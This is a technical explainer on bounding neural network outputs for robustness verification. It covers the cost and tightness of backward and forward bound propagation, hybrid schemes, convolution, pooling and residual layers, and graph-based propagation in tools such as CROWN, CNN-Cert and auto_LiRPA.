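The lines used in a backward pass depend on each neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u, so a verifier has to bound all the hidden layers before it can bound the output. How it bounds the hidden layers determines most of the running time and much of the tightness.

### A backward pass for every neuron

Full CROWN uses the backward recursion for the hidden layers as well as for the output:

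1. The first layer's pre-activations are linear in the input, so concretization gives their exact bounds.
2. These bounds fix the lines for layer 1. The verifier then treats layer 2 as if it were the output, starts with A = W⁽²⁾, goes back to the input and concretizes.
3. The results fix the lines for layer 2, and the verifier starts again from layer 3. It continues in this way up to the real output.

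Each hidden neuron has its own row of A, so it effectively gets its own backward pass. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the step as two bounding problems per neuron, one for the lower bound l and one for the upper bound u.

To work out the cost, suppose that the network has m layers of n neurons and also n inputs. Bounding layer k takes k − 1 products of A with a weight matrix. Both are n × n, so each product takes n³ multiplications. Crossing the activation functions only rescales the entries of A, which takes n². Adding up the layers gives

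n³(1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)) = n³ m(m − 1)/2

CROWN does this twice, once for each of its two coefficient matrices. Zhang and colleagues give the running time as O(m²n³). Doubling the width n multiplies the time by eight, and doubling the depth m multiplies it by about four.

An ordinary pass through the same network takes about mn² multiplications, and the network has mn neurons. Full CROWN therefore takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass per neuron. Xu and colleagues likewise give its running time as O(Nr), where r is the time of an ordinary pass and N is the number of neurons that need bounds.

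Bounding the hidden layers accounts for about 99.9% of the multiplications in the 4×[1024] digit classifier from the previous section, which has 784 inputs and three hidden layers. For each of the two coefficient matrices, bounding the second hidden layer takes 0.8 billion multiplications and bounding the third takes 1.9 billion. The last backward pass, for one margin, takes 2.9 million.

Even exact values of l and u would lose information, because they describe a layer only as a box. Chiu and colleagues make this point about ℓ2 perturbations. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is, which is 32 times for n = 1,024. The lines must hold over the whole box, including combinations of pre-activations that no allowed input produces.

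### Forward mode

Forward mode goes through the network once, from the input to the output. For each layer it keeps two linear functions of x, one below the layer's values and one above. Moving from one layer to the next takes three steps:

1. Concretize the two functions to get l and u for every neuron in the layer.
2. Choose each neuron's lines and apply them. If the slopes are not negative, the lower line applied to the lower function gives a linear lower bound on the post-activation, and the upper line applied to the upper function gives an upper bound.
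3. Multiply by the next weight matrix. For a lower bound on the next layer, positive weights take the lower functions and negative weights take the upper ones. For an upper bound it is the reverse.

Forward mode computes the pre-activation bounds as it moves through the network, so it needs no backward pass. But it stores one coefficient per input for every neuron. With n₀ inputs, each layer takes n²n₀ multiplications, and the whole network takes about mn²n₀. Xu and colleagues write this as O(Dₓr), where Dₓ is the number of inputs that can vary.

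Only inputs that vary count towards Dₓ. A perturbation that only brightens an image has a single parameter, so forward mode takes about as long as a few ordinary passes. Xu and colleagues also suggest forward mode for generative models, which may turn a short input into a large output.

How much time forward mode saves depends on the network's shape. On the 4×[1024] classifier, it needs 1.6 billion multiplications per coefficient matrix, against 2.7 billion for full CROWN. The saving is limited because the network has nearly as many inputs (784) as neurons in a layer (1,024). The relative saving is larger on a network with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the size of the collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified. There, forward mode takes about 62,500 multiplications for the hidden layers and full CROWN takes about 1.3 million, 21 times as many.

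### What forward mode loses

A new second hidden layer for the running example shows the price. This time let

- p = ReLU(y1) + 1
- q = ReLU(y1) + 2

and let the output be ReLU(q) − ReLU(p). Both p and q are always positive, so these two neurons are always on and the output is q − p, which equals 1 for every input. The only unstable neuron is the first one, with y1 between −1 and 3.

With interval arithmetic, ReLU(y1) lies in [0, 3], so p lies in [1, 4] and q in [2, 5]. Subtracting gives q − p ∈ [2 − 4, 5 − 1] = [−2, 4].

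**Forward mode.** With a lower slope of 1, y1 ≤ ReLU(y1) ≤ 0.75y1 + 0.75. Forward mode applies both lines before it reaches the second layer, which gives

- y1 + 1 ≤ p ≤ 0.75y1 + 1.75
- y1 + 2 ≤ q ≤ 0.75y1 + 2.75

A lower bound on q − p takes the lower function of q and the upper function of p, and an upper bound takes the other two:

0.25y1 + 0.25 ≤ q − p ≤ −0.25y1 + 1.75

Both are at their worst at y1 = −1, so the result is [0, 2].

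**Backward mode.** The pass starts from q − p and substitutes the definitions of p and q, giving (ReLU(y1) + 2) − (ReLU(y1) + 1). The ReLU(y1) coefficients cancel before linear bounds replace the neuron, so the result is exactly 1 whatever slope the verifier would have chosen.

Forward mode cancels shared dependence on the input but not a shared relaxation error. Once it has replaced ReLU(y1) by a band between two lines, p and q each contain a copy of the band, and the subtraction treats the two copies as independent. A better slope reduces the resulting error but doesn't remove it. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives [0.25, 1.75], the best result for any slope between 0 and 1, while a slope of 0 gives [−2, 4], the same as interval propagation.

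Xu and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and a lower slope of 0 everywhere. The last row below comes from checking the network's linear pieces:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Forward mode | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward pass with forward mode's l and u | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact | −33 | 18.9 |

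Forward mode improves only the upper bound here. The backward pass improves the lower bound by a quarter. Both methods use the same lines for every neuron, so this improvement comes entirely from adding coefficients before choosing between lines.

The same loss can occur in backward mode if a program stores finished linear bounds and combines them later. *GEAR* (2026), which describes a solver for optimization problems with nonlinear constraints, does this to avoid repeating the propagation. According to the paper, a sum of stored bounds is valid but may differ from the bound a new pass on the combined output would give. In the example, adding the stored lower bounds on q and on −p gives 0.25y1 + 0.25, so the lower bound is 0 again instead of 1.

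### Going back only part of the way

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of methods between forward mode and full CROWN. Relaxed-CROWN-v goes back at most v layers from the layer it is bounding, then substitutes the linear functions of x already stored for the layer it has reached. With v = 1 this is forward mode, which the paper calls linear bound propagation, and with v as large as the network's depth it is full CROWN.

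In the example, going back one layer from the output reaches p and q and gives [0, 2]. Going back two layers reaches y1, where the terms have cancelled, and gives exactly 1. Real networks have dependencies of many lengths, so a larger v should recover more of them but take more computation.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that forward mode and full CROWN are always at least as tight as intervals if the verifier chooses suitable lines. For a ReLU, a lower slope of 0 is suitable, according to Xu and colleagues. Ties are possible, since forward mode with slope 0 only matched the intervals for q − p. CROWN's usual rule has no such guarantee, as its loose lower bound on g showed.

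### Cheap hidden layers, then one backward pass

Full CROWN spends nearly all its time on the hidden layers, so a verifier can bound those with a faster method and keep the backward pass for the output. The hidden-layer bounds l and u will be wider, which makes the lines fit less closely, but the final pass still adds up coefficients across the whole network.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the version with intervals, CROWN-IBP, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They designed it for training, which requires bounds for every image in every round. Intervals are fast but very loose early in training, which can make training unstable, while linear relaxation could slow training by a factor of hundreds. CROWN-IBP runs an interval pass forwards and then a single CROWN pass backwards from the margins. On a small four-layer digit classifier,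 the earlier linear method of Wong and Kolter was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and took 4 times as much memory, even with random projections to speed it up.

Xu and colleagues extended the scheme to other kinds of network and added a second scheme that uses forward mode for the hidden layers. The table compares the costs, where D_y is the number of outputs. The last column gives the number of multiplications for one margin on the 4×[1024] classifier, counting only one coefficient matrix for linear bounds.

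| Method | Time, in ordinary passes | Multiplications on 4×[1024] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about 2 | 6 million |
| Intervals, then backward | order of D_y | 9 million |
| Forward mode | order of Dₓ | 1.6 billion |
| Forward, then backward | order of Dₓ + D_y | 1.6 billion |
| Backward throughout | order of N | 2.7 billion |

A backward pass after forward mode adds little computation if the network has few outputs, so there is little reason to use forward mode alone on a classifier.

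The first two-layer example, where p = f + 1, q = g and h = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), shows how the choice of l and u affects the output. All linear bounds use CROWN's slopes:

| Source of the bounds on p and q | p | q | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, with intervals for h too | [−2, 3] | [−1, 3] | [−3, 3] |
| Intervals, then backward for h | [−2, 3] | [−1, 3] | [−2.5, 2.1] |
| Backward throughout | [−1, 1.5] | [−1.5, 3] | [−2.67, 1.5] |
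| The tighter of the two for each limit | [−1, 1.5] | [−1, 3] | [−2.5, 1.5] |
| Exact | [−1, 1] | [0, 3] | [−2, 0] |

Full CROWN gives the better upper bound on h, and the hybrid gives the better lower bound because intervals bound q more tightly from below. Keeping the tighter limits for every neuron gives both of these bounds. The interval pass adds very little computation, so a verifier that runs full CROWN can do this routinely. On a deep network with ordinary weights, intervals widen quickly from layer to layer, so they will be tighter less often than in this example.

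### Bounding only the unstable neurons

An interval pass can also identify stable ReLUs, which don't need a backward pass because tighter values of l and u would not change their lines.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes Luna, a program that works this way. It computes interval bounds first, then runs backward passes only for the neurons that may still be unstable. It skips a layer if the layer has no unstable neurons, or if only linear operations separate the layer from the input, since intervals are then exact for a box-shaped input set. After the hidden layers, it runs the backward pass for the output. A user can also skip the hidden-layer passes, which gives the CROWN-IBP scheme.

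The time saved is proportional to the share of stable neurons. If intervals prove nine tenths of a layer stable, A has a tenth as many rows and the pass takes about a tenth of the time. This shortcut works because ReLU has two linear pieces. A sigmoid neuron is curved everywhere, so its bounding lines always depend on l and u, and a tighter range always helps.

The share of stable neurons depends on ε and on training. Most neurons in a trained network may be stable at a small ε, but few are at a large ε, where interval bounds in deep layers become too loose to identify even those few. The shortcut therefore saves the least computation on the problems that take longest to verify.

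### The modes compared on text

The word-replacement tests that Xu and colleagues ran on an ordinarily trained Transformer and LSTM also compare the modes. The Transformer had one layer with 4 attention heads and a hidden size of 64. The LSTM had one layer that read the text in both directions, also with a hidden size of 64. Texts were at most 32 tokens (words or similar units) long. For the Transformer, the percentages of texts that each method verified as correctly classified were:

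| Words replaced, at most | Intervals | Forward | Forward, then backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 38.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing intervals with linear bounds. The final backward pass adds about four percentage points at every budget, which is worth the small amount of extra time. Xu and colleagues report no figures for backward mode throughout, so we cannot tell how much is lost by using forward bounds on the hidden layers. The test does show that linear bounds can be useful on a Transformer without special training, at least on a very small one.

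On the LSTM, intervals again verified 0.6% of the texts and both linear methods verified none, although the network classified 84.9% of unchanged texts correctly. An LSTM applies the same operations for each word, so its depth is roughly the length of the text, and it multiplies varying quantities together at every step. Relaxation errors probably build up over these steps until the bounds are useless.

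### Memory

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Lyu and colleagues point out that full CROWN needs a matrix A between any two layers, so its peak memory grows with the largest product of two layer sizes. They found that verifying a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network took more than 12 GB.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. A convolutional layer with 32 channels over a 32 × 32 image has 32,768 neurons. If the pass goes from one such layer to another and stores every entry of A as a four-byte number, the sizes are:

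| What the program stores | Entries | One matrix | Lower and upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CROWN, from one such layer to another | 32,768 × 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Forward mode, 3,072 inputs | 32,768 × 3,072 | 0.4 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Final backward pass, one margin | 1 × 32,768 | 0.13 MB | 0.26 MB |

The structure of convolutions can reduce the first figure, as the next section explains. A program can also split A into groups of rows and process one group at a time, since no row depends on another. This limits peak memory but leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, and it loses some of the speed a graphics processor gains from handling many rows at once.

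Tuning the lower slopes takes more time and memory. Luna repeats the full CROWN computation at every tuning step, then differentiates through all of it to find a better slope for each unstable neuron. Differentiation normally requires keeping the intermediate matrices, so splitting A into groups saves less memory.

A single backward pass from the output can also become expensive when the network has many outputs. Xu and colleagues measured this during training on four graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total. They used the largest batch (the number of images processed together) that fitted in memory, which the table gives in brackets after the seconds per pass over the training data:

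| Network and data | Outputs | Ordinary training | Intervals | Intervals, then backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7.6 (9,500) | 11.2 (3,000) | 46.5 (600) |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.8 (4,000) | 19.7 (1,200) | 130 (260) |
| Seven-layer convolutional, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 22.2 (3,600) | 56.5 (1,100) | 4,344 (12) |
| ResNeXt, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 21.5 (3,200) | 59.4 (900) | 5,581 (12) |

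ResNeXt is a deeper design with parallel branches, and Tiny ImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes. With 10 classes, the hybrid was 6 and 19 times slower than ordinary training. With 200 classes it was 196 and 259 times slower, roughly as expected from the factor D_y, and only 12 images fitted in memory at once. Two other designs did not fit in memory at all on Tiny ImageNet. Training can avoid this problem by bounding a single loss value instead of 200 margins.

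### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still builds on these schemes. Chiu and colleagues write that bound propagation now scales to networks with millions of neurons, while semidefinite programming, a tighter kind of relaxation, still takes too much computation above about 10,000. They say this also rules out using it to bound the hidden layers, where tight bounds are critical for deep networks. Full CROWN faces the same obstacle, but semidefinite programming requires far more computation for each neuron.

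The figure of millions cannot refer to a full matrix A between two very large layers, because one matrix between layers of a million neurons each would fill 4 TB. Verification at that scale presumably depends on few unstable neurons, layers with a special structure, or hidden-layer bounds that take fewer resources to compute. Chiu and colleagues cite the figure as background and did not measure it themselves.

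Running time also depends on the implementation. Luna is written in C++, while auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of slope-tuned CROWN, is a Python library from Xu and colleagues. On benchmarks from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, Luna's developers report that it starts faster than auto_LiRPA, runs faster overall, and produces bounds at least as tight. The comparison covers only benchmarks whose operations Luna supports, so it excludes networks that use tanh or max-pooling.

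## How are convolution, pooling and residual layers handled?

The 4.3 GB coefficient matrix estimated in the previous section is mostly zeros if the two convolutional layers are neighbours. A convolutional layer arranges its neurons in a grid with several channels, and each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer, often 3 × 3 positions in every channel. The weights for that window form a filter, and the layer applies the same filters at every position. With 32 channels, each neuron has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights, compared with 32,768 in the dense version.

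Fast-Lin and CROWN accepted only fully connected layers, so users had to expand every convolution into a dense matrix first. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng et al., 2018) avoids this expansion. Its main observation is that a linear bound on a convolutional layer keeps the form of a convolution as the backward pass goes through the activation functions and then the preceding convolution.

### Windows instead of matrices

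Take one neuron at position p of the grid. Its filter has a weight W(i, j) for the earlier neuron at offset i from p in channel j. In an upper bound on the neuron, the coefficient on the earlier neuron's pre-activation is

A(p, i, j) = W⁺(i, j)·a_U(p + i, j) + W⁻(i, j)·a_L(p + i, j)

This is the sign split of the backward recursion, where a_U and a_L are again the slopes of the earlier neuron's two lines. The constant and the lower bound also follow the recursion. Neurons outside the window have zero coefficients, so CNN-Cert stores only the coefficients inside it.

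Suppose a one-dimensional layer subtracts neighbouring post-activations, so that its filter is (1, −1). The layer before adds neighbouring inputs, v1 = x1 + x2, v2 = x2 + x3 and v3 = x3 + x4, and applies a ReLU to each. If v1 and v3 lie in [−1, 3] and v2 lies in [−3, 1], CROWN's lines give these upper bounds:

| Output | After the neurons | After the earlier filter |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(v1) − ReLU(v2) | 0.75v1 + 0.75 | 0.75x1 + 0.75x2 + 0.75 |
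| ReLU(v2) − ReLU(v3) | 0.25v2 − v3 + 0.75 | 0.25x2 − 0.75x3 − x4 + 0.75 |

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, but the coefficients in its linear bounds differ between positions, because each earlier neuron has its own range and therefore its own bounding lines. The bound is a convolution whose filter changes with position. CNN-Cert saves work by leaving out the zero coefficients, but it cannot share one filter across all positions.

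Each step back through a convolution also widens the window. With filters of width k, a window of width w grows to w + k − 1. For the layers of 32 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, one coefficient matrix then takes this much memory, ignoring the edges of the grid:

| Convolutions gone back through | Window | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 38 MB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 105 MB |
| 4 | 9 × 9 | 340 MB |
| 8 | 17 × 17 | 1.2 GB |
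| Dense matrix | 32 × 32 | 4.3 GB |

Pooling layers and strided convolutions, which skip positions, widen the window faster. Going back through a 2 × 2 pooling layer that halves the grid doubles the window's width. The windows help mainly with the hidden layers' bounds, because the final pass usually starts from a fully connected layer, where the window already covers the whole grid, but that pass has only one row per margin.

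### The cost by formula and by stopwatch

Boopathy and colleagues give running times for a network with m convolutional layers, n filters of size k × k per layer, a stride of 1 and r × r inputs. CNN-Cert takes O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) time, compared with O(r⁶m²n³) for the equivalent fully connected network. The second figure is the running time of full CROWN from the previous section, with r²n neurons in each layer.

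Dividing the dense cost by CNN-Cert's gives (r/(mk))⁴. So the windows are an advantage as long as r is larger than mk, which is roughly the width that a window reaches after m layers. The formulas leave out constant factors, but the measured speed-ups also shrink with depth. These are for digit classifiers (r = 28) with five 3 × 3 filters per layer and ℓ2 perturbations:

| Layers | Dense cost ÷ CNN-Cert's, by formula | Fast-Lin's time ÷ CNN-Cert's | Sparse Fast-Lin's time ÷ CNN-Cert's |
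|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 474 | 11.7 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 30 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The last column is for a version of Fast-Lin that Boopathy and colleagues wrote with sparse matrices, which also skip zeros. It was faster than CNN-Cert on the largest networks. With eight layers of 20 filters, CNN-Cert took 422 seconds per image and sparse Fast-Lin took about 40% less. Fast-Lin is faster partly because it uses a single coefficient matrix, but on that network it certified a smaller ℓ∞ radius than CNN-Cert, 0.0112 compared with 0.0147.

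A forward pass needs about r²mk²n² multiplications, and by the paper's own formula CNN-Cert needs m⁵k²n times as many, or 46,000 times for four layers of five filters. The paper also says that CNN-Cert takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, but this is true only in the sense that both take polynomial time. The m⁶ in the paper's formula seems higher than necessary, since multiplying each window entry only by the k × k weights attached to it would give m⁴.

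### Batch normalization and average pooling

Batch normalization rescales a layer's values during training with the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. At test time the layer uses stored averages instead. With a stored mean μ and variance v, a learned scale g and shift h, and a small constant c that prevents division by zero, it computes

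s·y + t, where s = g/√(v + c) and t = h − sμ

At test time, batch normalization multiplies each input by a fixed scale s and adds a fixed shift t, so it is linear and the backward pass goes through it exactly. The pass adds A·t to the constant and multiplies each column of A by the matching s. Average pooling is also linear, with a coefficient of 1/N on each of its N inputs. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, does nothing at test time, so it needs no treatment.

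### The maximum of several inputs

A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each small group of inputs, usually a 2 × 2 block within one channel. The maximum is nonlinear in all of them at once. To bound it from above, let input i range over [lᵢ, uᵢ], and suppose that each input could be the largest. (If some input's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the verifier can drop it.)

Consider the corner of the box where input i is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. The maximum there is uᵢ. If a linear function has to equal uᵢ at each of these corners, only one number is left to choose, its value γ at the corner where every input is at its lower limit:

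U(x) = γ + Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − γ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ)

This function is a valid upper bound if γ lies between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit, which keeps every slope between 0 and 1. To prove this, let tᵢ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), the fraction of its range that input i has covered, and let T be the sum of the tᵢ.

- If T = 1, the point is a weighted average of the corners. U equals the same weighted average of the uᵢ, and the maximum can't exceed it because the maximum is a convex function.
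- If T > 1, lower the inputs that are not the largest until T = 1. The maximum stays the same and U does not rise, so U was high enough before.
- If T < 1, raise the largest input until T = 1. The maximum rises by the full amount and U by no more than that, since its slopes are at most 1. U is high enough afterwards, so it was before.

CNN-Cert chooses the γ for which the slopes add up to 1:

γ₀ = (Σ uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) − 1) / Σ 1/(uᵢ − lᵢ)

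The same slopes then give a lower bound, because a weighted average of the inputs never exceeds the largest of them. With more than two inputs, γ₀ can fall outside the allowed interval, in which case CNN-Cert moves it to the nearest end and corrects the lower bound with a constant.

For two inputs, a in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3], the sums give γ₀ = (1 + 1.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The slopes are (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25 and (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75, so

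0.25a + 0.75b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ 0.25a + 0.75b + 0.75

These lines are parallel, like Fast-Lin's, and for two inputs the two methods give the same lines. The maximum equals a + ReLU(b − a), and b − a ranges over [−1, 3], the same range as y1 in the running example. Fast-Lin's upper line for this ReLU, 0.75(b − a) + 0.75, gives the upper bound above, and its lower line gives the lower bound. CROWN would use a lower line with slope 1, which gives max(a, b) ≥ b.

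If a backward pass on b − a proved that b is always larger, the relaxation of the pooling would be exact. This can't be proved from the box, which has only the separate ranges of a and b, because those ranges overlap.

### Tighter lines for max-pooling

CNN-Cert's upper bound for max pooling can exceed the largest value the maximum can take. In the example, the bound rises to 3.5 at a = 2 and b = 3, where the maximum is 3. For four inputs that each range over [0, 1], γ is 0.75 and the bound is a quarter of the sum plus 0.75. This bound reaches 1.75, although the constant 1 is also a valid bound. The constant is lower on average too, since CNN-Cert's bound is 1.25 in the middle of the box.

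Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a bound called MaxLin that uses only the two largest upper limits. Let input i have the largest and input j the second largest. If lᵢ ≥ uⱼ, input i is always the maximum and the bound is exact. Otherwise

max ≤ uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ)

If another input is the largest, its value is at most uⱼ, and the upper bound is never below uⱼ. If input i is the largest, the linear upper bound is above xᵢ at the lower limit and equal to it at the upper limit, so it is at least xᵢ in between. For a and b, the upper bound is 0.5b + 1.5, which never exceeds 3. This bound belongs to CNN-Cert's family, with γ = 2. The lower bound is the input whose range has the highest midpoint, here b.

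An earlier method, Ti-Lin, chooses the pair of bounds with the smallest volume between them for the pooling step alone. Because a pooling layer usually follows an activation layer, Xiao and colleagues instead minimize the volume for the two steps together. They prove that their upper bound is the tightest by this measure when the activation is a ReLU whose upper line is the chord. CROWN's smallest-area rule for single neurons has the same weakness as Ti-Lin's rule, since it also treats one step in isolation.

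The experiments changed only the pooling lines and averaged results over 10 images. On a LeNet-style digit classifier (a small, early convolutional design) with pooling, the certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0120 with CNN-Cert's lines, 0.0186 with Ti-Lin's and 0.0209 with MaxLin's, and the running times were about the same. MaxLin's largest gain over CNN-Cert was on a five-layer network, where the radius rose from 0.0129 to 0.0271. MaxLin lost one comparison, on a sigmoid network, to 3DCertify, which searches a set of candidate upper bounds and took up to five times as long.

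### Skip connections add an identity

A residual block adds its own input to the result of two convolutions with an activation between them:

output = W₂ ∗ σ(W₁ ∗ y + b₁) + b₂ + y

Here ∗ is convolution, y is the block's input and the final + y is the skip connection. Going back through the second convolution and the activation functions gives coefficients A, and going back through the first convolution turns them into A ∗ W₁. The skip connection adds y with a coefficient of one, so the coefficients on the block's input are

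A ∗ W₁ + I

where I is the identity, which maps every neuron to itself. If the pass arrives from later layers with coefficients of its own, the skip connection carries those back unchanged, and the verifier adds them to the ones from the convolutional path.

The addition has to happen before the verifier takes a worst case. The smallest example has a skip connection that subtracts, ReLU(y1) − y1, with y1 between −1 and 3. The true range is [0, 1], because the expression is zero for positive y1 and −y1 for negative. Interval arithmetic subtracts [−1, 3] from [0, 3] and gets [−3, 4], seven times as wide. CROWN's lines give

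y1 − y1 ≤ ReLU(y1) − y1 ≤ 0.75y1 + 0.75 − y1

The lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 0.75 − 0.25y1, which is at most 1, so the resulting range of [0, 1] is exact. Fast-Lin's lower slope leaves −0.25y1, which gives a lower bound of −0.75 instead of 0.

With an additive skip connection, CROWN's slope can be the worse choice. For y1 between −1 and 3, the minimum of ReLU(y1) + y1 is −1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly that. CROWN's lower bound is 2y1, which has a minimum of −2, and Fast-Lin's is 1.75y1, which has a minimum of −1.75. A similar effect may explain one of the 2018 results, in which CNN-Cert certified an ℓ2 radius of 0.0361 on a residual network with five blocks using Fast-Lin's lines, but only 0.0283 using CROWN's. On the networks with two to four blocks, CROWN's lines gave larger radii.

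### The 2018 experiments

Boopathy and colleagues averaged over 10 random test images, each with one target class, to accommodate the slower methods. They repeated two networks with 100 images and got similar radii. Everything ran on a server CPU. On a four-layer digit classifier with 8,680 hidden neurons, the ℓ∞ results were:

| Method | Certified radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 0.0491 | 2.3 |
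| Fast-Lin | 0.0406 | 9.0 |
| Dual linear program | 0.0456 | 853 |

The best attack found adversarial examples at 0.149, three times CNN-Cert's radius. Part of the 2.3 seconds was probably start-up time, because CNN-Cert needed only 0.9 seconds for the other two norms and the norm affects only concretization. The linear program's radius is presumably smaller because its bounds on the hidden layers are looser, as in the Fast-Lin experiments.

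CNN-Cert certifies the same radius as CROWN when both use the same lines to bound the activation function. On an eight-layer ReLU network, both certified a radius of 0.0237, but CNN-Cert took 18 seconds and CROWN took 208. On a tanh network of the same shape, CNN-Cert certified 0.0124 and CROWN certified 0.0051, a difference Boopathy and colleagues attribute to CNN-Cert's more accurate lines.

Results for the other building blocks varied much more:

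| Network | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Attack | Attack ÷ certificate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet without pooling | 0.0273 | 0.124 | 4.5 | 10 |
| LeNet with max-pooling | 0.0120 | 0.171 | 14 | 10 |
| Four layers with batch normalization | 0.0105 | 0.079 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Residual, two blocks | 0.0197 | 0.035 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Residual, four blocks | 0.0166 | 0.068 | 4.1 | 28 |
| Seven layers, Tiny ImageNet | 0.0003 | 0.477 | over 1,000 | 5,492 |

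Pooling cut the certificate by more than half, even though the attack needed larger changes to the images to fool the pooled network. The smaller certificate therefore probably reflects a loose relaxation and is weak evidence of how robust pooled networks are. MaxLin's later certificate on a pooled LeNet was 74% larger than CNN-Cert's, which also suggests that the earlier relaxation was loose. The backward pass handles batch normalization exactly, so the low certified radius with batch normalization must have another cause. The attack succeeded at about half the distance it needed without batch normalization, which suggests that this network really was less robust, but this explains only part of the fivefold drop in the certificate.

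The Tiny ImageNet certificate took an hour and a half per image to compute and covered only pixel changes smaller than a tenth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. CNN-Cert showed that the method could run on such a network, but the guarantee was not yet useful.

### Convolutions and pooling in current tools

Graphics processors cut running times within two years. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, which uses the sparsity of convolutional and residual layers and stops early where it can. GPUPoly verified a residual network with 34 layers and almost a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. On large residual networks trained on adversarial examples, it verified 1,299 images, while CROWN-IBP verified none. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly, which has the same precision as GPUPoly,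 needed about 29 hours on a CPU for one image on a network of this kind, and 41 hours on another.

The auto_LiRPA library supports convolutions, residual connections and both kinds of pooling on graphics processors, according to the description of its parent tool, α,β-CROWN, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN combines slope-tuned bounds with branch-and-bound. MathWorks documents two modes for its convolutions. The default, "patches", is efficient but may not support every architecture, while "matrix" is slow but supports more. The names suggest the same choice as in 2018, between a window for each neuron and the full matrix.

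Other competitors propagate sets of possible values forward through the layers. PyRAT does this with zonotopes for convolutional and other networks. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which add linear constraints to zonotopes, and a variant called ImageStar for convolutions. Convolution is linear, so a star set passes through it without approximation.

Max-pooling remains the harder operation. Xiao and colleagues note that Marabou, an exact verifier, handles max-pooling in ReLU networks because the maximum is piecewise linear, but does not support networks with sigmoid or tanh. Their linear bounds for max-pooling do not depend on a particular verifier, and they report using them in CNN-Cert, 3DCertify and α,β-CROWN.

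## How does the method work on any network graph?

Before 2020, researchers had to write a new derivation and program to extend linear bound propagation to each new architecture, as they did for residual, recurrent and graph convolutional networks and for Transformers. Xu and colleagues compare this with the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers worked out gradients by hand for every network. Their library, auto_LiRPA, reads a model written in PyTorch and derives the bounds automatically.

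### A network as a graph of operations

A computational graph is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its arrows never form a loop. Each node i holds a value hᵢ. Independent nodes have no arrows pointing to them and hold the network's input, weights or constants. Every other node performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, on the values of the nodes that point to it.

The same definition also applies to graphs that are not themselves networks. Li and colleagues apply it to V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), an expression from control theory in which π is a controller, f gives the system's next state, and V is a function that should decrease over time. If V and π are neural networks, the whole expression is a single graph in which V appears twice.

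The first neuron of the running example gives a small graph with a branch:

- y1 = x1 + x2 + 1, between −1 and 3
- z1 = ReLU(y1), between 0 and 3
- e = z1 − 1, between −1 and 2
- r = ReLU(e), between 0 and 2
- o = z1 − r

The node z1 has two successors, e and o. The output o equals the smaller of z1 and 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats z1 and r as independent and gives [0 − 2, 3 − 0] = [−2, 3] for o.

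### The backward pass on a graph

In a simple feedforward network, the backward pass holds a linear bound in terms of one layer at a time. On a graph, the bound may involve several nodes at once:

Σ Aᵢhᵢ + d ≤ h_o for every allowed input

Here h_o is the output and the sum runs over all nodes. At the start, the output's own coefficient is the identity matrix, and all other coefficients and d are zero, so the bound is an equality. The algorithm then works as follows:

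1. Count each node's successors, ignoring any that do not affect the output.
2. Take a node from the queue, which at first holds only the output.
3. Replace Aᵢhᵢ with a linear lower bound in terms of the node's inputs. Add the new coefficients to those that the inputs already have, add the constant to d, and set Aᵢ to zero.
4. Lower the count of each input by one. If an input's count reaches zero and it is an operation, add it to the queue.
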